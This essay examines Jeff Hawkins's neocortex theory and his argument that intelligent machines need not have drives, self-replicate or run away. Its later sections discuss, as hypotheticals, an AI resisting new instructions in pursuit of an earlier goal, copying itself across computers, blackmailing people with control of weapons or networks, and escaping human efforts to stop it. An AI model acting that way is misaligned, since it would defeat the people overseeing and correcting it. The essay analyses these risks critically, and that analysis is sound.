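# Jeff Hawkins's argument that intelligent machines need not have drives, replicate or be dangerous

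## Jeff Hawkins, the neocortex and the fear of runaway machines

Jeff Hawkins (born 1957) is an American engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm and, later, the brain-research company Numenta. Since *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, he has argued that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, produces intelligence. He says that fear, hunger and the urge to reproduce come from older parts of the brain, and that engineers can copy the neocortex without copying these drives. He concludes that intelligent machines are unlikely to turn on people or multiply out of control.

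Hawkins's conclusion depends on three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that a system can be intelligent and have no drives of its own. The second is that a machine will have dangerous drives only if its designers put them in. The third is that machine intelligence will not multiply itself in a short time, because learning takes time. Somebody could accept the first claim and still reject the second, arguing that training might produce drives nobody intended.

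### From handheld computers to the brain

Hawkins became interested in the brain before he worked on handheld computers. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jeff Hawkins* (2007), he dates the interest to September 1979, three months after he left Cornell University with an engineering degree. *Scientific American* had devoted an issue to the brain, and in the closing article Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, complained that neuroscience had plenty of data and no theory. Hawkins was then working for the chip maker Intel. He wrote to Gordon Moore, one of its founders, proposing that Intel work on the problem, but an Intel engineer told him that nobody would figure out brains in their lifetime. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also rejected him; he says its researchers wanted to build intelligent machines without thinking about brains.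 The University of California, Berkeley, admitted him to a doctoral programme in biophysics, where he wrote a 60-page paper on how the cortex might work. The chairman of the neurobiology group liked it but told him he could not pursue it because no professor there did that kind of research.

He went back to the computer industry, planning to spend four years there, but stayed much longer. His stated aims included becoming well known enough that neuroscientists would listen to him and earning enough to pay for the research himself. He founded Palm in 1992, and its first product, the Zoomer, was slow, bulky and expensive, and failed. For the next one, Hawkins made a wooden model with a piece of chopstick for a stylus, and decided that the product had to fit in a shirt pocket, cost under $300 and respond instantly. It became the PalmPilot. The National Academy of Engineering, which elected him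 in 2003, credited him with the first commercially successful handheld computer. He also co-founded Handspring, which made the Treo smartphone, in 1998.

In 2002 Hawkins founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, and in 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm, and the researcher Dileep George. He told the Computer History Museum that he had not wanted another business. But he thought that academic science tested ideas slowly, and that he might get 50 scientists to work on his theory, whereas a successful technology could get 10,000 engineers working on it.

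Engineers had reason to listen to Hawkins because he had shipped products that many of them carried, and he offered them a single algorithm to look for instead of a catalogue of brain parts. Brian Kernighan, co-author of the standard textbook on the C programming language, hosted his talk *Understanding the brain as a memory system* (2005) at Princeton. Hawkins also spoke at the 2007 annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, according to BrainFacts' *Dialogues Lecture* (2007). Ciencia en Canoa's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) reports that he had given hundreds of talks, at universities and at companies from Google to small startups. Still, a good record in product design is not evidence about the brain, and the review of *On Intelligence* at Fourmilab called his model of the cortical algorithm "sketchy".

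### The memory-prediction framework

In his 2017 article for IEEE Spectrum, *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, Hawkins describes the human brain as something like a reptile's brain with a neocortex added. The spinal cord controls reflexes, the brain stem controls breathing and heart rate, and the midbrain controls emotions and basic behaviours. Mammals also have a neocortex. In humans it is a sheet about 2 millimetres thick and, when flat, the size of a large dinner napkin. It has some 30 billion nerve cells and takes up about 75 percent of the brain's volume. Hawkins calls the rest of the brain the "old brain".

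The neocortex has dozens of regions, including some for vision, touch and language, but its circuits look much alike everywhere. In the 1970s, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that regions differ mainly in the input they receive and hardly at all in how they work. Neuroscientists still disagree about how uniform the tissue is. Hawkins takes the uniformity as a sign that the neocortex uses one general learning method, and he reasons that whoever finds that method will have the core of intelligence.

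In *On Intelligence*, that method is a cycle of memory and prediction. A region of cortex first stores sequences of patterns. One of the book's examples, according to a summary hosted by Microsoft, is the alphabet, which people know as a sequence and most struggle to recite backwards. Once a region has stored a sequence, it can predict what comes next from the opening. It then compares the prediction with the input. If the two match, the region passes only a short label for the whole sequence up to the next region, which works with longer stretches of time and more abstract patterns. If they do not match, the unexpected details travel upwards until a higher region can fit them into a sequence of its own. Details that no region can fit reach the hippocampus, which holds new memories and which Hawkins places at the top of the hierarchy. With repetition, the new pattern becomes familiar to lower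 regions and is no longer unexpected.

In later papers from Numenta, a prediction is a physical state of a nerve cell. A nerve cell has thousands of connections, most of them too far from the cell body to make it fire. When a familiar pattern arrives at these distant connections, it raises the cell's voltage a little, which makes the cell ready to fire. If the expected input comes, the ready cells fire slightly sooner than their neighbours and suppress them. If the input is a surprise, no cell is ready. In the model in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure* (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017), the network then picks cells to represent the new input and grows connections from them to whatever else is active at that moment, so that those cells will be ready next time. This kind of learning requires a stream of input and a record of what followed what, but not a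 teacher or a reward.

Hawkins bases his definition of intelligence on this. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by its behaviour in conversation. Hawkins thinks this was a mistake, because he sees prediction as the proof of intelligence and behaviour as a by-product of it. Much of his later case about drives depends on this definition. If intelligence consists of memories and predictions, a machine could have any level of it without having drives. Many AI researchers instead define intelligence as the ability to reach goals in a wide range of settings. Under that definition, describing an intelligent machine soon requires asking what its goals are.

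The framework also gives the old brain a role. Montana State University's *Chapter 5*, a set of notes on the book, says that memory and prediction let an animal use its old brain more effectively. An animal with no neocortex already gets hungry and looks for food. A neocortex lets it remember where the food was yesterday and go straight there, but in this framework the hunger itself does not come from the neocortex.

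Twenty-two years on, the general idea has held up better than the engineering advice. Developers train today's large language models to predict the next fragment of text. *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026), a tianpan.co piece for software engineers, credits Hawkins's book with the central idea but judges that he was almost certainly wrong about how to build such a machine.

### The Thousand Brains Theory

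The 2004 theory could not fully explain how people predict what they will touch. When someone reaches into a black box to identify a hidden object, such as a coffee cup, one touch with one finger is rarely enough. After a few touches, most people recognize the cup and can predict what the finger will feel wherever it moves next. A stored sequence of sensations cannot explain this, because the finger may take a path it has never taken before. To make the prediction, the brain must know where on the cup the finger is.

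Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui therefore proposed that every cortical column in the sensory cortex receives both a sensory input and the location of the sensed feature on the object. A column is a piece of cortex about one square millimetre in area that runs through all the layers, and the human neocortex has room for roughly 150,000 of them. A column learns an object as a set of features at locations, much as a computer-aided design file stores a shape.

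Recognition then works by elimination. If a finger touches a smooth curved wall, the object could be a cup or a bowl. If the finger then moves and touches a handle where a cup or a jug would have one, only the cup fits both touches. Five fingers can do the same in a single grasp. The thumb's column narrows the object to a cup or a bowl, the index finger's column narrows it to a cup or a jug, and long-range connections between the columns strengthen the candidate they share, a process Hawkins calls voting. In simulations by Hawkins and colleagues, a network with one column learned to recognise hundreds of objects, each with tens of features, and networks with several columns needed far fewer movements to recognise an object.

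The weak point in 2017 was the location signal. The researchers acknowledged that they had deduced its existence and could not yet give a complete mechanism for it. Two years later Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*. Grid cells are nerve cells in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, that track where an animal is. Each fires at many places in a room, in a repeating triangular pattern, so it takes several groups with different spacings to identify one place. If each group distinguishes 20 positions before its pattern repeats, ten groups together distinguish about 20¹⁰, or some ten trillion. The cells update as the animal moves, even in the dark. Hawkins and his colleagues propose that every cortical column contains similar cells, which track a fingertip in the space of a cup the way ordinary grid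 cells track a rat in a room. Such a space, with its own system of positions, is called a reference frame.

The paper adds a second type of cell, as a prediction and not as an observation. Grid cells take a location and a movement and give the new location. The proposed "displacement cells" run the sum the other way:

displacement = location 2 − location 1

If both locations are on the cup, the result is the movement that takes the finger from one to the other. If one location is on the cup and the other is on a logo printed on it, the result describes how the logo sits on the cup. This lets a column build new objects out of old ones without relearning every point.

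The brain therefore has hundreds and probably thousands of models of the cup rather than one master model, hence the name Thousand Brains Theory. Some models are visual and others tactile, and they settle on a common answer. Hawkins extends the theory to concepts, arguing that if all cortex has the same circuits, mathematics and language must also use reference frames. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a paper about software that follows the theory, states this without qualification: "All aspects of intelligence are created by the same sensorimotor mechanism."

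The step from touch to abstract thought is an inference from anatomy that goes beyond the evidence. Researchers have reported grid-like activity in several parts of the human and rodent neocortex. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, write in *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (2022) that the function of this activity outside the hippocampal area remains elusive.

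The displacement calculation is the part of the theory that matters most to the argument about dangerous machines. It gives the movement needed to reach a destination once the destination has been supplied. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hawkins says that the neocortex generates motor commands as well as perceiving, and he includes the ability to plan and execute in intelligence. So the system he wants engineers to copy can work out how to reach a destination. His claim that intelligence can be separated from drives requires the destination to be chosen outside that system.

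### The fear of an intelligence explosion

The fear that Hawkins answers is older than his theory. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

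Whether the process is an "explosion" depends on how long each machine takes to design its successor. If the first machine takes a year and every later machine takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, so an unlimited number of generations fits into that period. If every generation takes a full year, because each new machine has to learn about the world before it is useful, machines still improve, but people have a year between generations to notice and react. The claim that there will be no runaway in effect assumes the second case.

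The event is popularly called the singularity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge spread the term in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous with a 2005 book that put the date at 2045. Kurzweil relied heavily on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Edge's *The Next Wave* describes his reasoning as a set of "interlocked curves", in which another technology takes over when silicon chips stop improving. It treats the expectation as part of the belief system of Silicon Valley, where Hawkins made his career.

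Three famous men then brought the fear to a wider public. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that artificial intelligence was probably the biggest threat to human existence, and compared developing it to summoning a demon. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, because it would redesign itself faster and faster while people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in an online question session that he too was concerned and did not understand why some people were not. People soon understood anything Hawkins said on the subject in light of these warnings. A reader of steve.blog's *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), a report of one of Hawkins's talks, replied that he was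 in the Musk and Hawking "camp".

These warnings combine a worry about speed with a worry about what the machines would pursue. The second worry concerns drives and two kinds of goal. A drive is a standing push towards some outcome, such as survival, food or reproduction. Hunger is a drive because it keeps returning, whatever a person plans to do. A person or machine pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one. Someone who wants coffee looks for a cup only in order to drink it, and stops needing the cup once the coffee is gone.

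AI developers now use "agent" to mean an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools such as a web browser. They commonly shape an agent's behaviour by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward. A program that gets one point for each game it wins will, after enough games, favour the moves that tended to come before a win. Its designers chose the reward but not the moves, which they may not have foreseen, so it is harder than it sounds to say what designers have "put in" to a machine.

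Hawkins's argument is mainly about drives. He reasons that a machine without hunger, fear or an urge to breed has no motive to resist or displace people. His critics mostly grant that a machine need not have such drives, but they worry that a machine with an ordinary final goal could come to treat its own survival as a means to that goal.

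## What Hawkins argued from 2004 to 2016

Hawkins first made his case about drives and danger in the last chapter of *On Intelligence*. *The Future of Intelligence*, a set of Montana State University course notes on that chapter, reduces it to four questions: whether people can build intelligent machines, whether they should, why they would want to, and when it will happen. The chapter's discussion of whether people should build them already contains most of what he said about danger over the next twelve years.

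### The last chapter of *On Intelligence*

Hawkins thinks people can build such machines, and he describes how. Engineers start with a set of senses, which need not resemble human ones. They attach a memory that works on the same principles as the cortex. Instead of programming in rules or facts, they train it, much as adults teach children, until it has a model of its world. The machine need not look like a robot. One of his examples is a security system with sensors all over a town and its memory locked in a basement.

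He also estimates how much memory a machine would need to match a human cortex. If the cortex has 32 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and each takes two bits to record, the machine would need 8 trillion bytes. That would have filled about eighty of the hard drives then in home computers. Hawkins calls these figures rough guesses. He expects the wiring to be harder than the storage, because a single cortical cell may connect to five or ten thousand others.

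In discussing whether people should build intelligent machines, Hawkins first recalls that people feared steam engines and electricity, and later feared that computers would become sentient and turn against their owners. He thinks a home computer is about as likely to become sentient as a cash register. He then compares technologies by how much harm one accident or misuse can do. A single nuclear accident could kill or injure millions of people, a misused aircraft does much less damage, and telephones are almost entirely good. He expects intelligent machines to be among the least dangerous technologies ever developed.

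The history is weak evidence, because mistaken fears of electricity do not show which later fears are mistaken, and Hawkins himself says nuclear energy is dangerous. The comparison is more useful because it ties a technology's danger to how far the harm from one failure can spread, which is also why he worries about things that copy themselves.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had warned that intelligent robots would escape human control, swarm over the Earth and remake it for their own purposes. Hawkins likens this to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks grow back from their own splinters. He replies that Joy confuses intelligence with self-replication. Bacteria replicate without intelligence, and an intelligent brain cannot copy itself. Hawkins expects factories to mass-produce intelligent machines, but he considers this very different from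 the way bacteria and viruses multiply.

Hawkins traces the fear of hostile machines to a false analogy. People hate being enslaved, and intelligent people have tried to take over the world, so people expect the same of anything intelligent. Hawkins thinks resentment and ambition come from the old brain, so a machine with only the cortical algorithm will not want wealth, recognition or pleasure. Nor will it have anything like human emotion unless its designers work hard to add it. He expects few to try, since the machines will be most useful for work that people find boring or that human senses cannot handle.

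This picture of design fits badly with the recipe earlier in the chapter, in which nobody programs the machine's knowledge. The designers choose the learning method and the lessons, but they cannot list in advance everything the finished machine will contain. Hawkins could answer that the machine learns only predictions, so watching resentful people would teach it to predict resentment without making it resentful. That answer holds only if training produces nothing but predictions. If the trainers also reward some actions and discourage others, the machine may pick up tendencies that nobody chose.

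Hawkins also treats the absence of emotion as if it settled the question of goals. He lists smart cars among the early applications, but a car without fear or ambition still needs a destination and has to prefer some routes and manoeuvres to others. In the chapter, he writes a good deal about what machines will not feel but very little about how they will get the goals they need to be useful.

Hawkins also says that intelligent machines will have no special ability to destroy property or manipulate people, and that they will not give small groups dangerous power. Neither claim follows from his account of the brain. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, and somebody who can predict how people will react is well placed to manipulate them. He cautions that the machines will fail, as all technology does, so people should not rely on them too much, and that nobody should put the world's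 nuclear weapons under the control of a single computer. He allows that society may one day have to restrict what people do with intelligent machines, but thought in 2004 that this was a long way off.

Bob Colwell, a former chief architect of Intel's Pentium processors, discussed the book in the January 2005 issue of Computer. He admired the theory of the brain, but the closing part on machines felt to him like "a wild ride through someone's fantasies", as though a chapter were missing in between. He objected to the leap from brain theory to working hardware and did not address the argument about danger.

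Colwell described a case that bears on whether intelligence can exist without drives. He imagined a guard at the door of a school gymnasium, with orders to keep outsiders out and insiders in. A human guard knows without being told that the point is to protect the people inside, so he lets the fire department in. A computer would probably do the wrong thing. Colwell thought the computer lacked intention, and he was pleased that Hawkins emphasized intention. Yet on Hawkins's theory, a machine with a good enough model of what the school wanted could do the job without wishes of its own. It would still need something to make it act on the school's wishes, and Hawkins does not say what.

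### The case against a runaway, 2008

In June 2008 the magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity, Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008). In the introduction, quoted in Thinking as Hobby's *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008), Glenn Zorpette puts the time between generations of machines at weeks or days instead of years or decades. The report also includes short statements by well-known technologists, including Hawkins, who wrote that if "singularity" means machines designing machines so that intelligence grows exponentially in a short time, "it will never happen".

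He gave two reasons. First, intelligence depends largely on experience and training, so a bigger brain or a better algorithm is not enough. Second, exponential growth consumes exponentially more matter, energy and time, all of which are limited. He also disliked the word "singularity", which in physics means a point where some quantity becomes infinite, as at the centre of a black hole.

In the same statement, Hawkins said he expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, and that it might happen quickly. He expected the machines to be creative and to use language, and some of them to be self-aware. He therefore denied only that the intelligence of superhuman machines would run away once they existed. If such a machine were hostile, slow improvement would give people time to respond but would not make the machine safe, so his argument for safety relies on his claims about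 drives.

Several other contributors rejected the singularity with less argument. Gordon Moore, to whom Hawkins had once written at Intel, called himself a sceptic and said he did not know why he felt that way. The psychologist Steven Pinker compared the idea to domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which people had also imagined but which never arrived. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, expected machines to become more intelligent gradually, not in a single event. The blogger behind Thinking as a Hobby was wary of certainty on either side and said that people who say something will never happen often end up looking silly.

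Vernor Vinge argued the opposite in the same issue. In the passage that Gizmodo reproduced, he imagines a research group trying variations on a general theory until one experiment works, after which the world changes within hours. He based this partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, and partly on the rise of humans, who could change things far faster than other animals.

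Hawkins's point about training is a good reply to this scenario. He later wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the neocortex knows almost nothing at birth. A laboratory that found the right algorithm would therefore have the equivalent of a newborn. The laboratory would have to teach the machine a great deal about computing before the machine could improve on the laboratory's work. The machine would also have to learn chemistry before it could do useful research in that field.

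How much this slows progress depends on how long training takes. If design time starts at a year and halves with every generation, ten generations need just under two years of design. The whole series then lasts about twelve years if each generation takes a year to train, and less than three if each takes a month. Intelligence stays finite in both cases, so Hawkins is right that there is no singularity in the physicist's sense, but in the faster case he has not ruled out anything people feared.

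Hawkins compares training an intelligent machine to raising a child, which takes years. His later description of learning, in a 2017 article in IEEE Spectrum, gives reasons to expect both slow and fast machines. He says that intelligent machines will learn as brains do, by moving and noticing how their inputs change. A machine that learns about staplers by handling them must wait for the stapler to respond, which supports his view that training will be slow. But he adds that the movement can be virtual, as when a program follows links on the web, and that a few glances or touches are often enough to learn something new. He also imagines machines that work at the scale of molecules and think and act a million times as fast as a human. At that speed, twenty years of experience would take about ten and a half minutes, if the machine's surroundings could respond that fast.

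His argument from resources is weaker. Exponential growth always stops somewhere, but it can go a long way first. A bacterium that divides every twenty minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours, even though the food may then run out. To rule out a runaway on these grounds, Hawkins would have to show that machines will reach their limit not far above human ability, and he gives no reason to think so.

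### Viruses and self-replication, 2014 to 2017

Hawkins spoke at the iHuman conference in San Mateo, California, in December 2014, two months after Musk's warning at MIT. 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* reports him as saying that the many smart people who thought machine intelligence was really dangerous were wrong. He said his company wanted to find the general principles of intelligence, which engineers could then modify without being faithful to biology, and was not trying to make machines human-like. He expected to finish the work in less than five years. The summary on steve.blog includes the distinction he had drawn ten years earlier, that artificial intelligence is not inherently dangerous but the ability to self-replicate is.

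He said he was far more worried about people in a laboratory making a new virus. 33rd Square took him to mean a computer virus, although a virus made "in some lab" sounds more like a biological one. The comparison works with either. A virus has no intelligence, but it is dangerous because every copy can make more copies, so one release can reach millions of victims. An ordinary machine, however clever, does its damage in one place and stops when somebody switches it off. On Hawkins's 2004 scale, which ranks dangers by how far one failure can spread, a new virus would rank with nuclear accidents, and a machine that cannot copy itself would rank with cars.

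His account of the old brain suggests another reason to fear replication. Animals have hunger and fear because ancestors with those drives left more offspring. The same selection acts on anything that copies itself with occasional errors, so the versions best at surviving and spreading become common whether or not anybody wanted them. Factory-made machines do not go through this process as long as people decide which designs to make.

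The virus example is awkward for Hawkins's 2008 argument that limited resources prevent a runaway. Viruses have limited resources too, because they need hosts, and an epidemic slows when it runs short of people to infect. Hawkins still considered a new virus more frightening than machine intelligence, and he was right not to be reassured by that limit.

Hawkins took his case to the technology press with an essay for the news site Re/code in March 2015, "The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us.", and an interview with the same site in June 2016. The 2017 article no longer discussed danger from machines. In it, Hawkins worried that people were not aiming high enough, because humanity's survival might depend on intelligent machines. He wanted them to cure diseases, and to travel to other planets, mine resources, build structures and solve complex problems without help in places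 where humans could not survive.

The comparison with cars and telephones fits such machines somewhat less well. A machine that runs a mine on another planet, with nobody nearby to repair or supply it, has to look after itself and find its own materials. It can do this without feelings, but its designers would have to build or train into it some of the behaviour that drives produce in animals.

### The argument in numbered premises

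The argument below is a reconstruction based on Hawkins's statements from these years, as he did not set it out formally. The premises in the second group are partly implicit.

The separation claim, that a system can be intelligent and have no drives of its own, follows from these premises:

1. Intelligence consists of learning a model of the world and making predictions from it.
2. The neocortex does this, using one general method.
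3. Fear, ambition and desire come from the old brain.
4. Engineers can build the method of the neocortex without building the old brain.

The design claim, that a machine will have dangerous drives only if its designers put them in, needs two more:

5. Learning a model of the world does not produce drives, however much the machine learns.
6. Drives need machinery of their own, which designers would have to add on purpose.

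The no-runaway claim, that machine intelligence will not multiply itself in a short time, has separate support:

7. A machine becomes intelligent largely through experience and training.
8. Training takes a long time in every field, and there is no way around it.
9. Exponential growth uses up resources, and resources are limited.

Hawkins's claim that intelligence can be separated from drives depends most on the premise that drives come from the old brain. If the neocortex also helps produce drives, engineers who copy it may copy some of them. The claim also depends on defining intelligence as prediction rather than as the ability to reach goals.

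The design claim depends on the premise that learning does not produce drives. Hawkins's anatomical argument does not establish this premise, because it concerns where drives come from in animals, and a machine might acquire something that works like a drive in another way, such as through training by reward. Even if it is possible to build an intelligent machine without drives, it may be easy to build one that has them by accident.

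For the reasons given above, limited resources alone cannot support the no-runaway claim. The claim needs the premise that training has no shortcut, but that premise also has a difficulty, which comes from *On Intelligence* itself.

### Copying a trained machine

Montana State University's notes list four long-term advantages that Hawkins saw in intelligent machines: speed, capacity, new kinds of senses and replicability. People can copy an intelligent machine's knowledge because it is stored as data, whereas every new surgeon has to go through medical school.

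By Hawkins's figures, a network connection that carries a billion bits a second would move the 64 trillion bits of his artificial cortex in about 18 hours. Training the original might take years. In the same chapter, he doubts that anyone will ever copy a human mind into a machine, because no known or imagined method could record the trillions of details involved. This problem does not arise with an artificial memory, because engineers have built it and can read every part of it.

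So only the first machine in each field needs the long training, and the rest need only a copy of what it learned. Copies can also divide the learning between them. If ten fields take a year each, one machine needs ten years to learn them all, but ten copies can learn one each and finish in a year. Even if nobody knows how to merge ten trained memories into one, the machines can consult each other as human colleagues do. Hawkins's premise that training takes a long time in every field is still true of an individual machine, but we can infer much less from it about how fast the whole group can learn.

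Copying does not by itself make machines smarter, however, because each copy has the same abilities as the original. A million copies might design a successor more quickly by working together, but the successor would still need training, and if its design is very different, its makers may not be able to transfer the old memories to it. In the example of the ten generations, copying shortens the design time but not the training time. This leaves a weaker version of the no-runaway claim, in which the number of intelligent machines could grow very fast but their ability would grow only as fast as new designs could learn. Whether that is slow enough to be reassuring depends on how long a new design takes to train.

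The copying also makes Hawkins's distinction between intelligence and replication less clear. He is right that neither requires the other, as the bacterium and the brain show. But he also wrote in 2004 that computers, like brains, cannot directly self-replicate. This is true of hardware, since no computer can build another one alone, but software could already copy itself. The Slammer worm had spread across the internet this way the year before the book came out, and Vinge used it in 2008 as a model for how fast a machine takeover could go. If the intelligence is in the data, a machine can reproduce without a factory, as long as it has access to another computer that can run the copy.

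Hawkins can partly defend his claim that intelligent machines need not replicate. He expected engineers to move from hard drives to silicon chips made specially for brain-like memory, and a copy of an intelligent program would be useless on a computer without those chips. Whoever controlled the chips would control the number of machines. The defence fails if intelligent programs can run on ordinary computers, or if the special chips become as common as ordinary ones.

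Hawkins gave the assurance in 2014 that the danger lies in self-replication, not in intelligence. But an intelligent program that can operate computers as well as a skilled person would be able to copy files, including its own. His assurance covers such a program only if it has no reason to copy itself or no access to a machine that could run the copy.

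## The argument in A Thousand Brains and his statements since 2021

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins discusses how an intelligent machine gets its goals, a question he had mostly passed over in 2004. One chapter describes what engineers would have to build, and the next, about ten pages long, answers people who fear the result. He then spends five chapters on human intelligence, which he does consider a threat to humanity's survival.

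### The neocortex as a map

Hawkins argues that an intelligent machine needs three things: a body, which may be virtual; some of what the old brain supplies in animals, such as goals and a sense of danger; and a learning system that does the work of the neocortex. He compares the learning system to a map, which shows where things are and how to get from one to another but has no goals, no matter how much detail is added.

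The map comparison suits his later theory, in which the neocortex stores knowledge in reference frames and can work out a route once something else supplies the destination. But a paper map does nothing, whereas Hawkins's neocortex plans and controls movement. A satellite navigation system would be a closer match. It has no desire to go anywhere either, but once a driver enters a destination, it finds a new route to it after every wrong turn. People who worry about machines with goals have in mind something like a navigation system connected to the steering wheel, and the map comparison is little help in predicting how such a system would behave.

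To explain how goals reach the neocortex, Hawkins imagines a conversation between it and the old brain. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that it knows two places nearby that used to have food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. It describes both routes calmly. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that raise the heart rate. It may also release chemicals into the neocortex that in effect tell it to drop the plan.

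In Hawkins's account, the neocortex offers plans and the old brain chooses between them. He accepts that a machine designed without an old brain needs something else to make those choices. Nobody would want to send robots to build a settlement on Mars, he says, and then find them lying in the sun all day charging their batteries. He argues that useful machines need motivations and that engineers will have to design mechanisms to provide them.

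This narrows the claim that a system can be intelligent and have no drives of its own. The claim may be true of the learning system, but the robots on Mars will also have something that pushes them to build, and their safety depends on the combination.

Hawkins says that a machine's goals could be fixed, like the desire to eat, or learned, like a society's idea of a successful life. Learned goals are a problem for his claim that machines will have dangerous drives only if designers put them in, because such goals would depend partly on what the machine encountered.

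Hawkins wants engineers to build any goals on top of safety measures. He mentions the laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey, but his practical example is his own car, which responds to the pedals until it detects an obstacle he is about to hit, then overrides him and brakes. Automatic braking works because engineers can define the danger using quantities a sensor measures, such as distance and speed. But a robot on Mars may have to judge something no sensor measures, such as whether a cheaper seal will still protect the people living behind it in ten years.

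Hawkins also expects some machines to be conscious, but he doesn't think this would make them want to live. In the book's foreword, the biologist Richard Dawkins explains that, on this view, switching off a conscious machine would not be murder, because a machine without an old brain would not fear death. Dawkins admires the book but suspects that this claim will be controversial, as will the claim that such a machine would bear people no ill will.

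### Fast thinking and slow learning

The book also develops the claim that machine intelligence will not run away. A nerve cell needs at least five milliseconds to do anything useful, and Hawkins says transistors can work almost a million times faster. He argues that machines still won't learn a million times faster, because most knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world. The robots on Mars might solve a problem in an instant, but they would drill through metal no faster than a person, and heavy materials bend or break if moved too quickly. He expects them to prepare Mars several times faster than people could. Similarly, machine neuroscientists would have to wait for laboratory rats to be trained, and machine cosmologists would have to wait for telescopes.

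Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for problems of this kind. If thinking makes up a fraction *p* of a job, and a machine thinks *s* times as fast as a person, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes up 90 percent of the time a job requires, a machine that thinks a million times as fast finishes the job about ten times as fast. If thinking takes up 99 percent, the machine finishes about a hundred times as fast. Nearly all the remaining time goes to the part of the job that the machine can't speed up.

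So a great deal depends on how much of the work of improving intelligent machines is thinking. Hawkins names two activities that could go very fast: some kinds of mathematics, and learning by a program that follows links and opens files on the internet. AI research has a good deal in common with both, since researchers mostly write software and test it on computers. Hawkins's partial answer is that his own team's simulations take days to run, however fast anyone thinks. But a faster computer would shorten those simulations, whereas it would not speed up a rat's behavior in an experiment.

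He also argues that "superhuman" intelligence is impossible, by which he means intelligence better than people's at every task. Such a machine would have to fly every type of aircraft, speak every language and know the architecture of every city. Even then, scientists who discovered something by experiment would know it before the machine did, unless machines had replaced all the scientists. He is probably right, but a machine could still be dangerous if it were much better than people at a few things, such as persuasion or breaking into computers. A company can drive its competitors out of business without being better than all of them at everything. Hawkins himself expects some machines to be smarter, faster and more capable than humans.

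He also does not think that a bigger artificial brain would automatically be much more powerful. The main visual region of the neocortex can be twice as large in one person as in another, and the person with the larger region sees finer detail but has no special powers. Adding new regions might achieve more, since this is part of the difference between monkeys and humans, and he sees no obvious limit to the size of an artificial neocortex. But he argues that a new machine of any size starts out ignorant, and that its knowledge can't be turned up with a knob like the heat on a stove.

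As he did in 2004, Hawkins expects engineers to train one machine and copy what it has learned. Training a construction robot might take years, but engineers could then transfer its learned connections to a dozen identical robots. He adds that they could reprogram the robots the next day with entirely new skills.

### The two improbabilities

Hawkins used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice in 2004 to discuss machines that multiply, and in 2021 he uses it to discuss a machine that will not stop. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and does not know how to end the spell. In the modern version, somebody tells a machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns all the Earth's resources into paper clips.

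Hawkins replies that this kind of goal misalignment requires two improbable things. The machine must accept its first instruction and ignore later ones, and it must control enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it.

On the first, he asks why anybody would design such a machine. He argues that nobody would build a self-driving car that accepted one destination and then refused to stop or go anywhere else. The designers would also have to make it lock the doors and disconnect the steering wheel, the brake pedal and the power button. He allows that somebody could build a car that pursued its own goals, but says an ordinary self-driving car will not develop goals by itself.

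This is a good answer to the worry that designers will be foolish. Many critics worry instead that a machine might resist a new instruction because obeying it would prevent the machine from carrying out an earlier one, even though nobody designed it to resist. The car in Hawkins's own example is a mild case of a machine that puts a standing goal ahead of the driver's latest order. Hawkins would point out that the engineers intended that. But they also had to decide when the car should obey, and a machine with more goals would require many more such decisions.

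On the second improbability, Hawkins says a machine would have to control most of the world's communications, production and transport, or find some other way to prevent people from stopping it. A rogue car could not do this. He also considers blackmail, since a machine in charge of nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, and one that controlled most of the internet could threaten to disrupt communications and commerce. He proposes limiting machines as people already limit each other. No single person controls the whole internet, and it takes more than one person to launch a nuclear missile.

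That is sensible advice, but it has little to do with the neocortex. How much a machine can control depends on how much people hand over to it and how well they guard the rest. Hawkins says that no machine can take over the world's resources "unless we let it", so this half of his argument depends on people being careful. The blackmail examples also show that a machine could be very hard to stop even if it controlled far less than most of the world's production and transport.

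The undated commentary *Nothing to worry about in AGI* makes a similar objection. It quotes Hawkins as saying that people could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, but don't. The commentator replies that cultures always believe this about themselves until their norms collapse, and that if norms are the only protection, people should be afraid. But Hawkins also says in the piece that he worries about the subject a lot and doesn't want to do something stupid.

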